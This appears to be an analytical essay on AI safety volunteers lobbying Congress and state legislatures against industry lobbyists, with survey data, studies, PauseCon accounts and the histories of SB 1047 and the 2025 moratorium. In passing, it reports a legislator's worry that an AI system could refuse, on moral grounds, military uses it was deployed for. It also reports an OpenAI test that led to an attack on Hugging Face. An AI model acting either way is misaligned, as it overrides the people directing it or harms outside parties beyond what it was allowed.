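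Only 101 staffers took part, a response rate of 9.6 percent. Still, the sample would have to be very unrepresentative to explain why 91 percent guessed too low.

Learning what constituents think can change how legislators vote. In a 2008 experiment reported by Washington Monthly, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals. They gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion.

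This is encouraging for anyone who thinks the public agrees with them. But Butler and Nickerson gave legislators a survey of the whole district, while a volunteer can speak only for herself. A good local poll would be more convincing evidence of what the district thinks than her own opinion. A company can pay for polls too, though it would have less reason to share results like those on AI in 2026.

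### Does it help to have no financial stake?

A volunteer who asks for a limit on AI usually gains no money from it, while a company's lobbyist is paid to argue for what the company wants. This difference doesn't seem to make legislators trust the volunteer more. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found almost the opposite effect when they asked staffers to imagine receiving letters about a bill.

Researchers randomly varied who had written the letters and asked staffers how well the letters represented constituents' opinions. The percentages are the share of staffers who answered "very" or "somewhat" representative.

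| Who wrote the letters | Staffers who thought them representative |
|---|---|
| Employees of a large local company | 62% |
| Constituents | 34% |
| Members of a nonprofit citizens' group | 29% |

The employees have a financial stake, since their jobs may depend on the company, yet staffers thought their letters were the best guide to local opinion. Staffers may see a large employer as important to the whole district, or they may assume that employees understand the bill. Having no financial stake didn't seem to help the other letter writers.

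The nonprofit result is especially bad for PauseAI US. More than a third of staffers who read about letters from nonprofit members called them "not at all" representative, compared with about 10 percent for letters from ordinary constituents. A volunteer might do better to introduce herself as a teacher from the district than as a member of a national campaign, provided she doesn't hide who organised the visit.

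Each group had only 17 to 36 staffers, and the researchers hadn't registered their predictions in advance, so the exact percentages could be quite inaccurate. Staffers also weren't significantly more likely to mention the employees' letters to their boss. The scenario involved letters, which don't let a staffer ask questions and judge whether the writer is sincere.

A legislator may have reason to doubt even an unpaid visitor. In some theories of lobbying, legislators discount advice from anyone whose goals are far from their own, whether or not that person is paid. A legislator who thinks a halt to frontier AI is extreme may trust a volunteer's facts no more than a company's. Some volunteers also have a professional interest in the subject, such as the April participant who worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

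### What an unpaid trip shows

Someone who takes two days off work and pays for a flight to Washington is much more likely to care about AI than someone who only says they do. The political scientist Ken Kollman developed a version of this argument in his 1998 book *Outside Lobbying*, about campaigns that get the public to pressure politicians. People are easier to mobilise when they already care about an issue, so a large campaign is a sign that the issue matters to voters.

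The effort behind a message matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of people in a district care strongly about AI. They are more likely than others to act, but a form email is so easy to send that many of the others will send one too.

| Action | Chance that someone who cares strongly does it | Chance that anyone else does it | Chance that a person who did it cares strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
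| Sends a form email | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Travels to Washington | 1% | 0.01% | 84% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For the trip, it is 0.05 × 0.01 divided by (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0001), or about 0.84. A staffer can learn a lot about a person from the trip but very little from the email.

Email has made this difference more important. A campaign can now produce 10,000 emails for about the same cost as 100, according to *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, by a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. The Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’* warns organisers, in a slight simplification of the paper's result, that legislators take messages less seriously when there are more of them. In the Foundation's 2010 survey, 53 percent of staffers thought that most campaigns of identical messages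 were sent without the constituents' knowledge or approval. Companies can also pay for fake public support, which gives offices another reason to be suspicious.

The effort of a trip is therefore good evidence that the visitor cares, but weak evidence of how many others in the district do. In the example, I assumed that 5 percent of people care strongly, but a single visitor couldn't show whether the real figure was 5 percent or 0.5 percent. A dozen visitors from different parts of the district would be much more informative, though a group of friends from one university might not be.

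The Michigan experiment also suggests that contact doesn't need to take much effort to work. The callers spent only a few minutes after a stranger phoned them, and the consulting firm handled the rest. If legislators judged how strongly people felt by the effort they made, 65 calls should have had more effect than 22. Bergan found no such difference, although with so few legislators in each group he could have missed one. A handful of easy calls may be enough to influence a state legislator who seldom hears from anyone about a bill.

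### Would people vote on AI?

Constituents have votes, which a company can't legally buy. If legislators respond to constituents mainly because they fear losing votes, legislators in close districts should respond most. Bergan found no sign of this in Michigan, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that staffers who expected a close race were generally no better at judging local opinion. Both samples were small, but the results suggest that fear of losing votes isn't the whole explanation.

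The public seems to agree with the volunteers about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans, even though the Republican president opposes a slowdown. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.9 points.

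But people can easily tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and never vote on the issue. In November's exit polls, voters cared most about the economy (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). Those who do care about AI also have no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job.

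Suppose 250,000 people vote in a House district and 64 percent of them, or 160,000, think AI is moving too fast. If one in a hundred of those would switch candidates over the issue, the margin would change by 3,200 votes, or about 1.3 percentage points, because each of the 1,600 switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. This would matter in a very close race, but most House members win by far more. If one in ten would switch, the margin would change by almost 13 points, and many members would have to pay attention.

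Data centres may be closer to that point than AI safety is. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community. Data centres were a campaign issue in Ohio's Senate race, and voters who opposed them backed the winner, Democrat Sherrod Brown (CBS News, 2026). Many of those voters might have chosen Brown anyway, so the exit poll doesn't prove that the issue won him the seat. Still, it gives politicians a more concrete reason to worry than a national poll about the speed of AI does.

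A cautious legislator may be swayed just by the worry that an opponent will use her record on AI against her in two years, even without proof that people will vote on the issue. Volunteers can encourage that worry, but it puts much less pressure on her than a threat from people who have already changed their votes.

### Are AI safety volunteers typical of their districts?

The volunteers probably don't represent their neighbours' views, since people who cross the country to talk about human extinction are bound to feel more strongly about it. Their main request, a treaty to halt frontier AI, also goes well beyond the opinion that AI is developing too fast. A volunteer can truthfully tell a staffer that most Americans share her concern about the pace, but the AP-NORC poll doesn't show that they support such a treaty.

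*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. This supports the volunteers' concern about control. But about half also rate promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer say the same about competing with China, so some people who want human control may also oppose a halt.

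Unusual constituents can still have influence. Gun owners who vote on a single issue have been influential for decades, even though most Americans want stricter background checks. There are many of these gun owners, and legislators know they vote. The AI volunteers are few and new, so they can't yet rely on the same reputation.

They also have trouble offering what offices most want from constituents, which is local information. Fitch and colleagues advise visitors to explain how a policy would affect the district and tell a personal story about it. One House legislative assistant told them, "My boss rarely acts if there isn't an impact on his district." In one of their examples, a food bank manager asked her Twitter followers to contact their representative about cuts to food aid. The representative's staff were annoyed at first, but before a later budget vote they contacted her because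 she knew about hunger in the district.

A volunteer from Boise may know much more than a lobbyist in Washington about a local employer that is replacing its staff with AI, or a school that is struggling with chatbots. She knows no more than the lobbyist about human extinction, which would affect every district equally. Preparation would also help, since only 12 percent of staffers in a survey in the WWF material said the typical constituent they met was "very prepared".

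Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his biggest worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks on Interstate 35. A legislative assistant could repeat that worry to a member of Congress in one sentence, and it would probably sound more like a local concern than a warning about superintelligence. But Theusch might ask for help for truck drivers rather than a halt to frontier AI.

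## How do legislative offices treat volunteers and professional lobbyists on AI?

Legislative offices are usually polite to both volunteers and professional lobbyists, and a volunteer who lives in the district has a reasonable chance of meeting a staffer. Professional lobbyists can also get meetings outside their home districts, and staff are more likely to consult them when writing a bill. AI volunteers have described many friendly meetings and a few lasting contacts with staff, but they can point to very little that a legislator did afterwards.

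### How the two visits differ

The table describes a typical visit to a congressional office. Offices vary a lot, and a lobbyist for a small charity may get much the same reception as a volunteer.

| Stage | Volunteer from the district | Company's lobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the meeting | Writes to the office and may wait weeks | Often knows the staffer and can approach any office |
| Who attends | Usually a legislative assistant or someone from the district office | Often the same assistant, but sometimes senior or committee staff |
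| What they discuss | Why the visitor is worried, and one request | Clauses of a bill, how they affect the company and who supports them |
| What the office records | The visitor's issue and position | The company's position, for a memo to the legislator |
| Follow-up | The volunteer has to keep writing | Either side may call |
| Drafting | Staff seldom ask for comments | Staff may ask for comments or suggested text |

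Congressional offices tend to count volunteers' messages together but identify companies by name. Nearly every office keeps a database of constituents' calls, emails and letters, sorted by issue and position, and many use addresses to screen out people who live elsewhere. Before a vote, a staffer can look up how many constituents wrote on each side. The staffer also works out which organisations have a stake in the bill and tells the legislator where they stand.

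### Who gets a meeting?

Donors meet more senior people than other constituents do. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In summer 2013, CREDO emailed 191 House offices to request meetings with about a dozen of its members from each district, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. A random third of the emails described these members as "local campaign donors", and the rest described them as "local constituents".

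| Whom the visitors got to meet | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The chief of staff or the member | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| The legislative director, deputy chief of staff or anyone above them | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Describing the visitors as donors more than tripled their chance of meeting a senior official. The result for members of Congress themselves is less certain, because it is based on a comparison of five meetings with three. The chance of getting any meeting hardly changed.

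The experiment concerned donors, not lobbyists, and the emails didn't say who had received the donations. Offices may have hoped for a donation themselves, or taken past donations as a sign that the visitors were serious about politics. *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (2015), the American Journal of Political Science's summary of the paper, notes that most political scientists had thought it obvious that donations don't affect how policymakers behave.

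CREDO sent each office at most two requests and never phoned, so a persistent volunteer could probably do better than 43 percent. But meeting someone senior had no visible effect on the bill. Legislators in both groups cosponsored it at the same rate, and only nine did so during the study, which is too few to tell whether access made a difference.

In a 2010 test, Senate offices were much more likely to grant a meeting to a lobbyist than to a private citizen. *Citizen and lobbyist access to Members of Congress* (Brodbeck, Harrigan and Smith, 2013) describes how one of the three researchers called all 100 offices to ask for a meeting with the senator about a health care bill, first as a private citizen and later as a registered lobbyist. He got 7 meetings as a citizen and 27 as a lobbyist. Only eight offices asked whether the lobbyist had any connection with the senator's state.

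This result is weaker evidence against volunteers than it looks, because the caller can have been a real constituent of only two of the 100 senators. The test therefore mostly compares a lobbyist with a citizen from another state, whom many offices have little reason to see. He also always called as a citizen first, so some offices might have been more willing to agree the second time. The test does show that a lobbyist can get meetings with senators' offices across the country, which no volunteer can do just by being a constituent.

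*A Foot in the Door* (Chin, Bond and Geva, 2000) describes a simulation in which 69 congressional staffers made scheduling decisions in the autumn of 1996. Constituents' requests had a significant advantage, while requests linked to a political action committee did not. The staffers knew they weren't filling a real calendar, so they may have favoured voters more than they would at work.

In a much larger survey, *More than Mere Access* (Furnas, LaPira and colleagues, 2023) described a meeting request to 436 congressional staffers and varied who was asking. Staffers were no more likely to agree to meet a donor or a lobbyist than a constituent.

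These results are more consistent than they first appear. In the CREDO experiment, donors were also only slightly more likely to get any meeting, and their main advantage was in whom they met. The Senate test found a large advantage for lobbyists, but it compared them with a citizen who in most cases was not a constituent. Together, the results suggest that an AI volunteer should request meetings with her own representative and senators, and expect to meet an assistant rather than the chief of staff.

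Lobbyists who donate may have a further, though limited, advantage. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* examines records of lobbying for foreign clients from 1998 to 2019 and finds that lobbyists sought access almost exclusively from legislators to whom they had donated. Donating was associated with a better chance of access only when the legislator belonged to the same party as the lobbyist and held similar views. This suggests that donations help lobbyists maintain relationships with allies more than they help them gain access to opponents. Lobbyists for foreign clients may, however, behave differently from those who work for an American AI company.

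### Whose help do offices ask for?

Furnas and colleagues also asked staffers whether they would use the visitor's information and recommend the visitor's position. Staffers said they would be more likely to do both when the information came from a think tank that shared their politics, especially if they were strong partisans. They even thought that such a think tank's information reflected what constituents wanted.

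A volunteer could bring a conservative office a report by a conservative think tank, and a liberal office one by a liberal think tank, instead of a campaign group's summary. But few think tanks of either kind support a treaty to halt frontier AI, while many more support transparency or testing.

Congressional staff also often contact interest groups themselves, especially on subjects that constituents don't write about, according to interviews with 18 senior aides in 2017 by the team that ran the 2016 survey of staffers. One legislative director said his office did this "because we want to hear from somebody". When his office decided to write a bill affecting an industry, he began by asking companies in that industry what they thought.

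For a staffer writing an AI bill, the companies are the obvious people to call because they build the systems and will have to follow the rules, and the office probably already has their lobbyists' phone numbers. The staffer can't call a volunteer she has never heard of, but a volunteer who visits before there is a bill could at least become a contact. Even then, she would probably take a question about computing thresholds to a paid safety group.

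Companies can also afford to offer staff much more than meetings. In late May 2026, the ITI Institute, a nonprofit linked to a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas. According to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026), the aides spent three days on tours, dinners and briefings with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The aides included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, and the legislative directors of two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force.

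The trip is better evidence of the industry's access to aides than of its influence on the bill. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, the draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years, four days after the aides got home, but its 269 pages must have been mostly written before the trip. The draft also required outside audits, while Shaw reports that the trade association and its members had lobbied for voluntary safety standards. If the aides spent eight hours a day with their hosts, each of them gave the industry as much time as 48 half-hour meetings with volunteers would take.

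Industry groups hold lobby days too. On 18 March, the technology trade group TechNet brought leaders of its member companies to Washington to meet senior officials for its 26th annual lobby day (TechNet, 2026). PauseAI US held its first national lobby day, PauseCon, less than a month later.

### Why staff need help with AI

Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, or about 150,000 for each member. In a House office, the same assistant may cover technology, foreign affairs, finance and energy, and junior policy staff can spend more than half their time on constituents' questions and requests. Committee staff specialise more and do most of the detailed work on bills, but there are about 40 percent fewer of them than in 1980.

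Congress also has little technical advice of its own. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Government Accountability Office's science and technology team, set up in 2019, has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, calls the team "better than nothing" in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, but doesn't think it replaces the old office. He says Congress could expand its support agencies but doesn't seem to want to.

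Legislators' worries about AI vary widely. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article that the office of Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat, posted on his website, describes a House subcommittee's discussion on 16 April, two days after PauseCon ended. One member was alarmed that federal workers might give chatbots sensitive government data. Another asked whether to outlaw the use of someone's likeness in AI pornography, and a third feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let the military use lethal force. An assistant preparing a member for such a discussion has to learn about several unrelated problems besides the risk of extinction.

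Someone who can reliably explain what has just happened in AI could save a staffer a good deal of time. Lobbyists give similar help, on a larger scale, to legislators who already agree with them. Volunteers can try this at almost no cost by sending an office a well-chosen article.

### The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition

The best-documented volunteer effort is the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which Max Blair, an oboist in the Pittsburgh Symphony, founded in February 2026. In an April commentary for PublicSource, a local news site, he called for federal legislation and an international treaty on frontier AI, and said the coalition wasn't against AI itself. He later wrote an account of his lobbying to persuade people in other cities to do the same, so he had a reason to emphasise what went well.

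Blair expected to need at least fifteen local organisations before an office would take him seriously. The League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh and the musicians' union joined his coalition early, but recruitment slowed, and he isn't sure why. Other safety advocates encouraged him to start lobbying anyway. At his first meeting with the staff of a local House member, he found that a small coalition with a simple website had enough credibility.

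The staffer Blair met was already worried about extinction from AI and had been urging the member to take it more seriously, but the member had repeatedly replied that he needed to see that it was a top priority for his constituents. Blair asked the office to support a treaty and to introduce a non-binding resolution saying that the United States should work towards one. He offered a model treaty written by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but told the staffer that he had no technical background and that experts would have to settle the details.

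An OpenAI test then led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Senator Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and sent the company 16 questions. Blair already had a contact in the House member's office, so he sent them good coverage of the incident. This led to a longer meeting with the legislative assistant who handles AI. Blair says the assistant has been very grateful for his updates and wants to stay in touch.

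All this took him two to six hours a week. When he wrote about it, another local office had still not answered him, and his work had not led to any law, resolution or public statement. He described his experience as a sample of one.

The case is good evidence that an amateur can get and keep access, but weaker evidence that one can persuade, because the first staffer agreed with Blair before they met. Blair may have made that staffer's job easier, since an aide pressing the member to act can now mention a local coalition that includes the League of Women Voters.

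The member's condition will be very hard to meet. A few letters can get an issue mentioned to a legislator. In the 2016 survey, staffers who imagined receiving 20 letters about a bill were much more likely to mention the letters to their boss than those who imagined two, and going from 20 to 200 made less difference. But an issue worth mentioning is still far from a top priority, and voters in November cared most about the economy. The member may also have been politely saying no. Blair could find out by asking what would count as proof, such as a certain number of letters or a well-attended public meeting.

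### What happened at PauseCon's meetings

PauseCon's organisers prepared their volunteers well. De Simone (2026) asked people to apply by 20 February, about seven weeks before the event, which left time to book meetings with offices. The organisers also prepared extra requests to put to members of relevant committees, such as holding a hearing on extinction risk.

The participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who wrote about the event visited five offices, all Democratic. Staff met with the group at four of them. At the fifth, Senator Cory Booker's, nobody was free, but the group left with a contact for later. No legislator sat through any of the meetings. Representative Veronica Escobar had planned to attend hers, but a vote delayed her and she only had time to say hello.

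The staffers asked sensible questions, including how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether PauseAI US works with AI companies. One office moved its meeting forward and sent two staffers instead of one. The participant hoped this showed interest, but said the meetings were hard to judge because staffers are supposed to be friendly and make people feel heard.

The participant's favourite meeting was at Escobar's office, where the participant and De Simone filled in for a constituent who couldn't attend. It wasn't really a volunteer meeting, because one of them worked for a research institute and explained the technology, while the other lobbied for a living and handled the policy. It went well partly because each had practised their half, an advantage professionals usually have. In another meeting, a nervous young man spoke to his own representative's staff and came out delighted. His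 visit is closer to what PauseAI US hopes thousands of people will do.

Because the members were Democrats, they had little influence over committees that Republicans controlled. That will change in January, so these contacts could become more useful if volunteers have maintained them. One organiser at the conference described following up with his representative's office for weeks until it was persuaded. A couple of the New Jersey volunteers left a meeting with leads on at least two more offices.

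### How staff react to talk of a ban

The Center for AI Policy had a much worse reception. It reported in 2025 that talk of a ban or pause on superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". It guessed that a unilateral American halt would be seriously considered only if there were protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. A smaller movement might be enough if there were good evidence that China, Britain and the European Union would join.

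PauseAI US's lobbyist had given a more hopeful account after visiting 16 congressional offices in late 2024. The lobbyist reported that many offices had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI, but that they were more open to the concern than one might expect, and occasionally even to a pause.

Both organisations had an interest in what they reported. The Center for AI Policy was asking for donations to lobby for more moderate rules, so it had reason to portray a ban as hopeless. PauseAI US wanted support for lobbying for a pause. The requests may also have differed, since a staffer who hears "pause" may imagine the United States stopping while China carries on, whereas PauseCon's volunteers asked for a treaty that would bind both. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner who spoke at PauseCon, recalled a staffer asking whether his group were "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy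 agreed that stopping alone would be foolish and proposed a negotiated deal, and the staffer reportedly became more thoughtful.

Staff may also be franker with professionals, because a voter from the district is more likely than a policy organisation to complain about a meeting that was cut short. If so, volunteers will get a warmer reception than paid advocates for the same proposal without being any closer to getting it adopted.

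*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Orpheus and hath, 2023) suggests that early interest in AI didn't lead to much action. Orpheus, who was working for the Center for AI Safety, describes 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. ChatGPT was only a few months old, and a mass email was enough to fill Orpheus's calendar. Many staffers wanted someone to explain the basics, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones.

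Orpheus found staffers surprisingly open to the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. They were often glad that someone was working on it but had no plans to do so themselves. About a tenth of the offices were considering legislation of their own or a major role in someone else's. Only about four staffers both cared a lot about extinction and were in a good position to help with a bill. That is around 6 to 8 percent of the staffers if each meeting was with a different person.

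Many staffers asked whether Orpheus had draft legislation. Orpheus didn't, and regretted it, because people seemed to take visitors with a draft more seriously. These meetings were more than three years ago, before super PACs were spending millions on AI and before Congress had several detailed bills. A general warning probably impresses staffers less now, and they are more likely to ask which bills the visitor supports.

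Paid campaigners can learn from many more meetings than a volunteer can. ControlAI's staff have briefed more than 140 lawmakers, while a volunteer with three congressional offices to approach may have three or four meetings in a year. Volunteers can learn some of the same lessons from Torres's cheat sheet. However, ControlAI ran its pilot in Britain, where ordinary members of parliament have few staff and campaigners can more easily brief the politician directly. Its successes there are weak evidence of how a legislative assistant in Washington will respond.

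### Can an amateur keep an office informed?

An amateur can do part of the job. Blair didn't need to know how to train a model to notice an important incident, find a trustworthy report on it and send it to someone too busy to look. A volunteer who does this for a year without exaggerating may well earn a staffer's trust. But turnover in Congress is high, so the staffer may leave before the volunteer does, and she then has to start again with the replacement.

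Explaining the basics of AI is less useful than it was in 2023, because staff have other ways to learn them. Penta Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 2,060 senior staffers in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, 27 percent let AI inform their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, and six in ten policymakers used AI at least once a day, most often for background research. A chatbot can explain large language models in seconds. The companies that volunteers want to restrain make most of the popular chatbots, though the survey doesn't show whether those chatbots give slanted answers about AI regulation.

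Staff can also turn to people who aren't asking for anything. Aubrey Wilson, a former congressional staffer now at the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, sends a monthly AI newsletter for Congress, advertised as having "no policy positions, no vendor pitches, no asks". Stanford University held a three-day course for staff in August, according to the programme, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A volunteer who wants a treaty can't claim to be neutral, and an office may reasonably suspect that she sends only the alarming news.

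A volunteer could reduce the suspicion that she sends only what helps her case by occasionally sending something that doesn't, such as a report that a company has fixed a problem. A company's lobbyist has a much larger conflict of interest, but he also has information to trade. He can tell a staffer how his company tests its models and what a proposed rule would cost it, which outsiders may be unable to find out.

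A volunteer can offer local news instead. A legislative assistant would find a short email about an AI-assisted attack on a hospital in the district more interesting than another general article about risk, and is unlikely to get that news from a Washington newsletter or from a chatbot without asking.

### State legislatures

Most first-hand accounts of lobbying on AI risk come from Congress. State legislators have small staffs and need outside help at least as much, but many meet for only part of the year. The Libertas Institute, a Utah think tank, describes a 45-day session in which legislators' inboxes fill up and they struggle to find time for constituents.

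PauseAI allows four to six weeks to get a congressional meeting. If a volunteer in Utah requested a meeting with a state legislator on the first day of the session and waited that long, she would get it between day 28 and day 42, when most bills would already have passed or failed. She would do better to ask in the autumn. A company's lobbyist in the state capitol can talk to a legislator in the corridor on the day an amendment appears.

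Some evidence from other issues suggests that state offices respond to campaigners. PauseAI US's lobbyist previously worked on environmental campaigns in Massachusetts and California and met about 60 state offices. Both legislatures passed the bills he supported, on clean energy and on protecting pollinators, despite opposition from the fossil fuel and pesticide industries. But he was a campaign worker backed by many volunteers and allies, so his record doesn't show what volunteers would have achieved without that organisation.

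### Good meetings are more likely to appear in print

Almost everything known about AI volunteers' meetings with legislative offices comes from people who want others to join them, and volunteers who get no reply from an office seldom write about it.

Published accounts can greatly overstate how often volunteers succeed if those who succeed are more likely to write about it. Suppose 50 local organisers approach their representatives and ten build a lasting relationship with an office. If five of those ten write about their experience, but only two of the other 40 do, five of the seven accounts (71 percent) will describe success, although only 20 percent of the organisers succeeded.

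Because staffers are polite, the writers often can't tell whether a meeting went well, which makes their accounts even harder to interpret. Orpheus and the PauseCon participant both said this about their own meetings. An introduction to a colleague or a request for more information is a better sign than a smile, because it takes the staffer some effort.

PauseAI US could produce much better evidence fairly cheaply. It could list every office its volunteers contacted, including those that never replied, and check a year later which members had cosponsored a bill or spoken publicly about extinction. It could also randomly choose which willing volunteers' representatives to visit first, and visit the rest a few months later. Comparing the two groups before the second round of visits would show how many members would have done these things without a visit.

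## What happened when volunteers and industry lobbied on the same AI bills?

AI safety volunteers have been on the winning side of one major fight in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that some of the richest technology companies wanted. But governors, parents' groups, unions and conservative activists also opposed the moratorium, and several of them probably mattered more than the volunteers. In California and New York, legislators passed three AI safety bills despite industry opposition, but one governor vetoed the toughest and the other two became law in a weaker form. There is no evidence that a volunteer's meeting with a legislator's office decided any of these outcomes.

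The table sorts the results by the four kinds of offset: being heard, stopping a bill, passing one and shaping its wording. Any offset is credited to the volunteers' whole side, including its paid organisations and government allies.

| Measure | What happened | What the volunteers' side achieved | Who probably mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Governor vetoed it | Heard, but no law | Governor Newsom |
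| Federal moratorium, 2025 | Senate removed it | Stopped a bill | A few Republican senators and their allies outside Congress |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Became law | Passed a bill but lost some of the wording | The bill's author, Newsom and his expert advisers |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025–26 | Became law, then legislators amended it | Passed a bill and saved some of the wording | Governor Hochul and the bill's sponsors |
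| Executive order on state AI laws, December 2025 | President signed it | Nothing | President Trump and his advisers |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, 2026 | None has passed | Heard, so far | AI incidents and warnings from insiders |

### SB 1047: a veto after two big majorities

SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for safety before release and held developers liable for some catastrophic harms. The bill passed the state Senate 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

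OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In August, State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm occurred. The companies had therefore influenced the wording before the bill reached Newsom, and most of them still wanted him to veto it.

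The main organised supporters of SB 1047 were professional groups. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto a setback for responsible AI around the world, because 32 of Forbes' top 50 AI companies are based in California. The companies' presence in the state may also be a reason for its governor to listen to them. Encode Justice was the closest of the three to a volunteer group, since many of its members were students, but it worked on the bill alongside two organisations with paid policy staff. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk also supported the bill.

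Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the "most expensive and large-scale models". In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This reason isn't very convincing, because a year later he signed SB 53, whose main duties also fall on the largest developers. He may have objected more to what SB 1047 required of the companies than to which models it covered.

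That doesn't prove lobbying money determined Newsom's decision. Nancy Pelosi and other well-known California Democrats had publicly opposed the bill, as had Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford. Newsom could have agreed with them without hearing from any lobbyist. He could also have worried that companies would move, whether or not they threatened to.

Supporters urged the public to contact Newsom, but there is no sign that this influenced him. Governors are hard for volunteers to influence. Newsom had 80 times as many constituents as a member of the Assembly, so each letter counted for much less, and people already expected him to run for president, which gave him reason to consider voters outside the state. A company with a good lobbyist has to persuade only one person at this stage.

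Overriding the veto was never a realistic plan for the bill's supporters. It required two thirds of each chamber, which meant 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, where they had 48. California's legislature hasn't overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

### The moratorium that the Senate removed

In May 2025, the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. The Senate can pass such a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but under the Byrd Rule each provision has to affect federal spending or revenue. The Senate Commerce Committee's version of 5 June therefore linked the moratorium to $500 million of new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

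Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the committee, led the effort to pass it. Axios' *Senator Cruz and his Big Tech pals* (2025) reports that the White House and some of the world's richest companies backed him. His opponents included unions, religious organisations, conservative commentators and more than 100 consumer and children's groups, as well as governors, members of state legislatures and both Republican and Democratic attorneys general.

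AI safety volunteers also lobbied against the moratorium. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Urgent Americans call your senators and tell them you oppose*, supplied scripts for calls and emails. One script asked senators to object that the moratorium broke the Byrd Rule. The argument was sensible, but the link to broadband funding was designed to defeat it, and the Senate's parliamentarian let the provision stay. The post also encouraged people to call Budget Committee members who represented other states and introduce themselves as concerned citizens. Offices often screen out calls from non-constituents, so these calls probably had little effect.

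In Albuquerque, volunteers met to write to New Mexico's two senators, Ben Ray Luján and Martin Heinrich. The invitation, *Don't give Trump the last say on AI! Letter writing party*, listed PauseAI among its resources and told people that their voices count for more in a small state, which is true because New Mexico has as many senators as California. Both senators are Democrats, and their party already opposed the moratorium, so the letters can't have changed how either voted, though they may have encouraged the senators to work harder against it.

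#### Why 99 to 1 is misleading

Democrats and their independent allies held 47 of the Senate's 100 seats, and Vice President Vance could break a tie, so the opponents needed at least four Republicans to vote to remove the moratorium. The most important was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Over the last weekend of June she agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and made exceptions for laws protecting children and artists. That Monday she withdrew from it and joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision.

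WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports that Cruz thought the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. He blamed "outside interests" for its failure. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, its supporters had no reason to go on record in favour of it. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The Senate Commerce Committee's official notice, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, gives the right count, but the count hides how close the fight was. A few days earlier, the same senators might well have passed a weaker moratorium.

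#### Why Blackburn changed her mind

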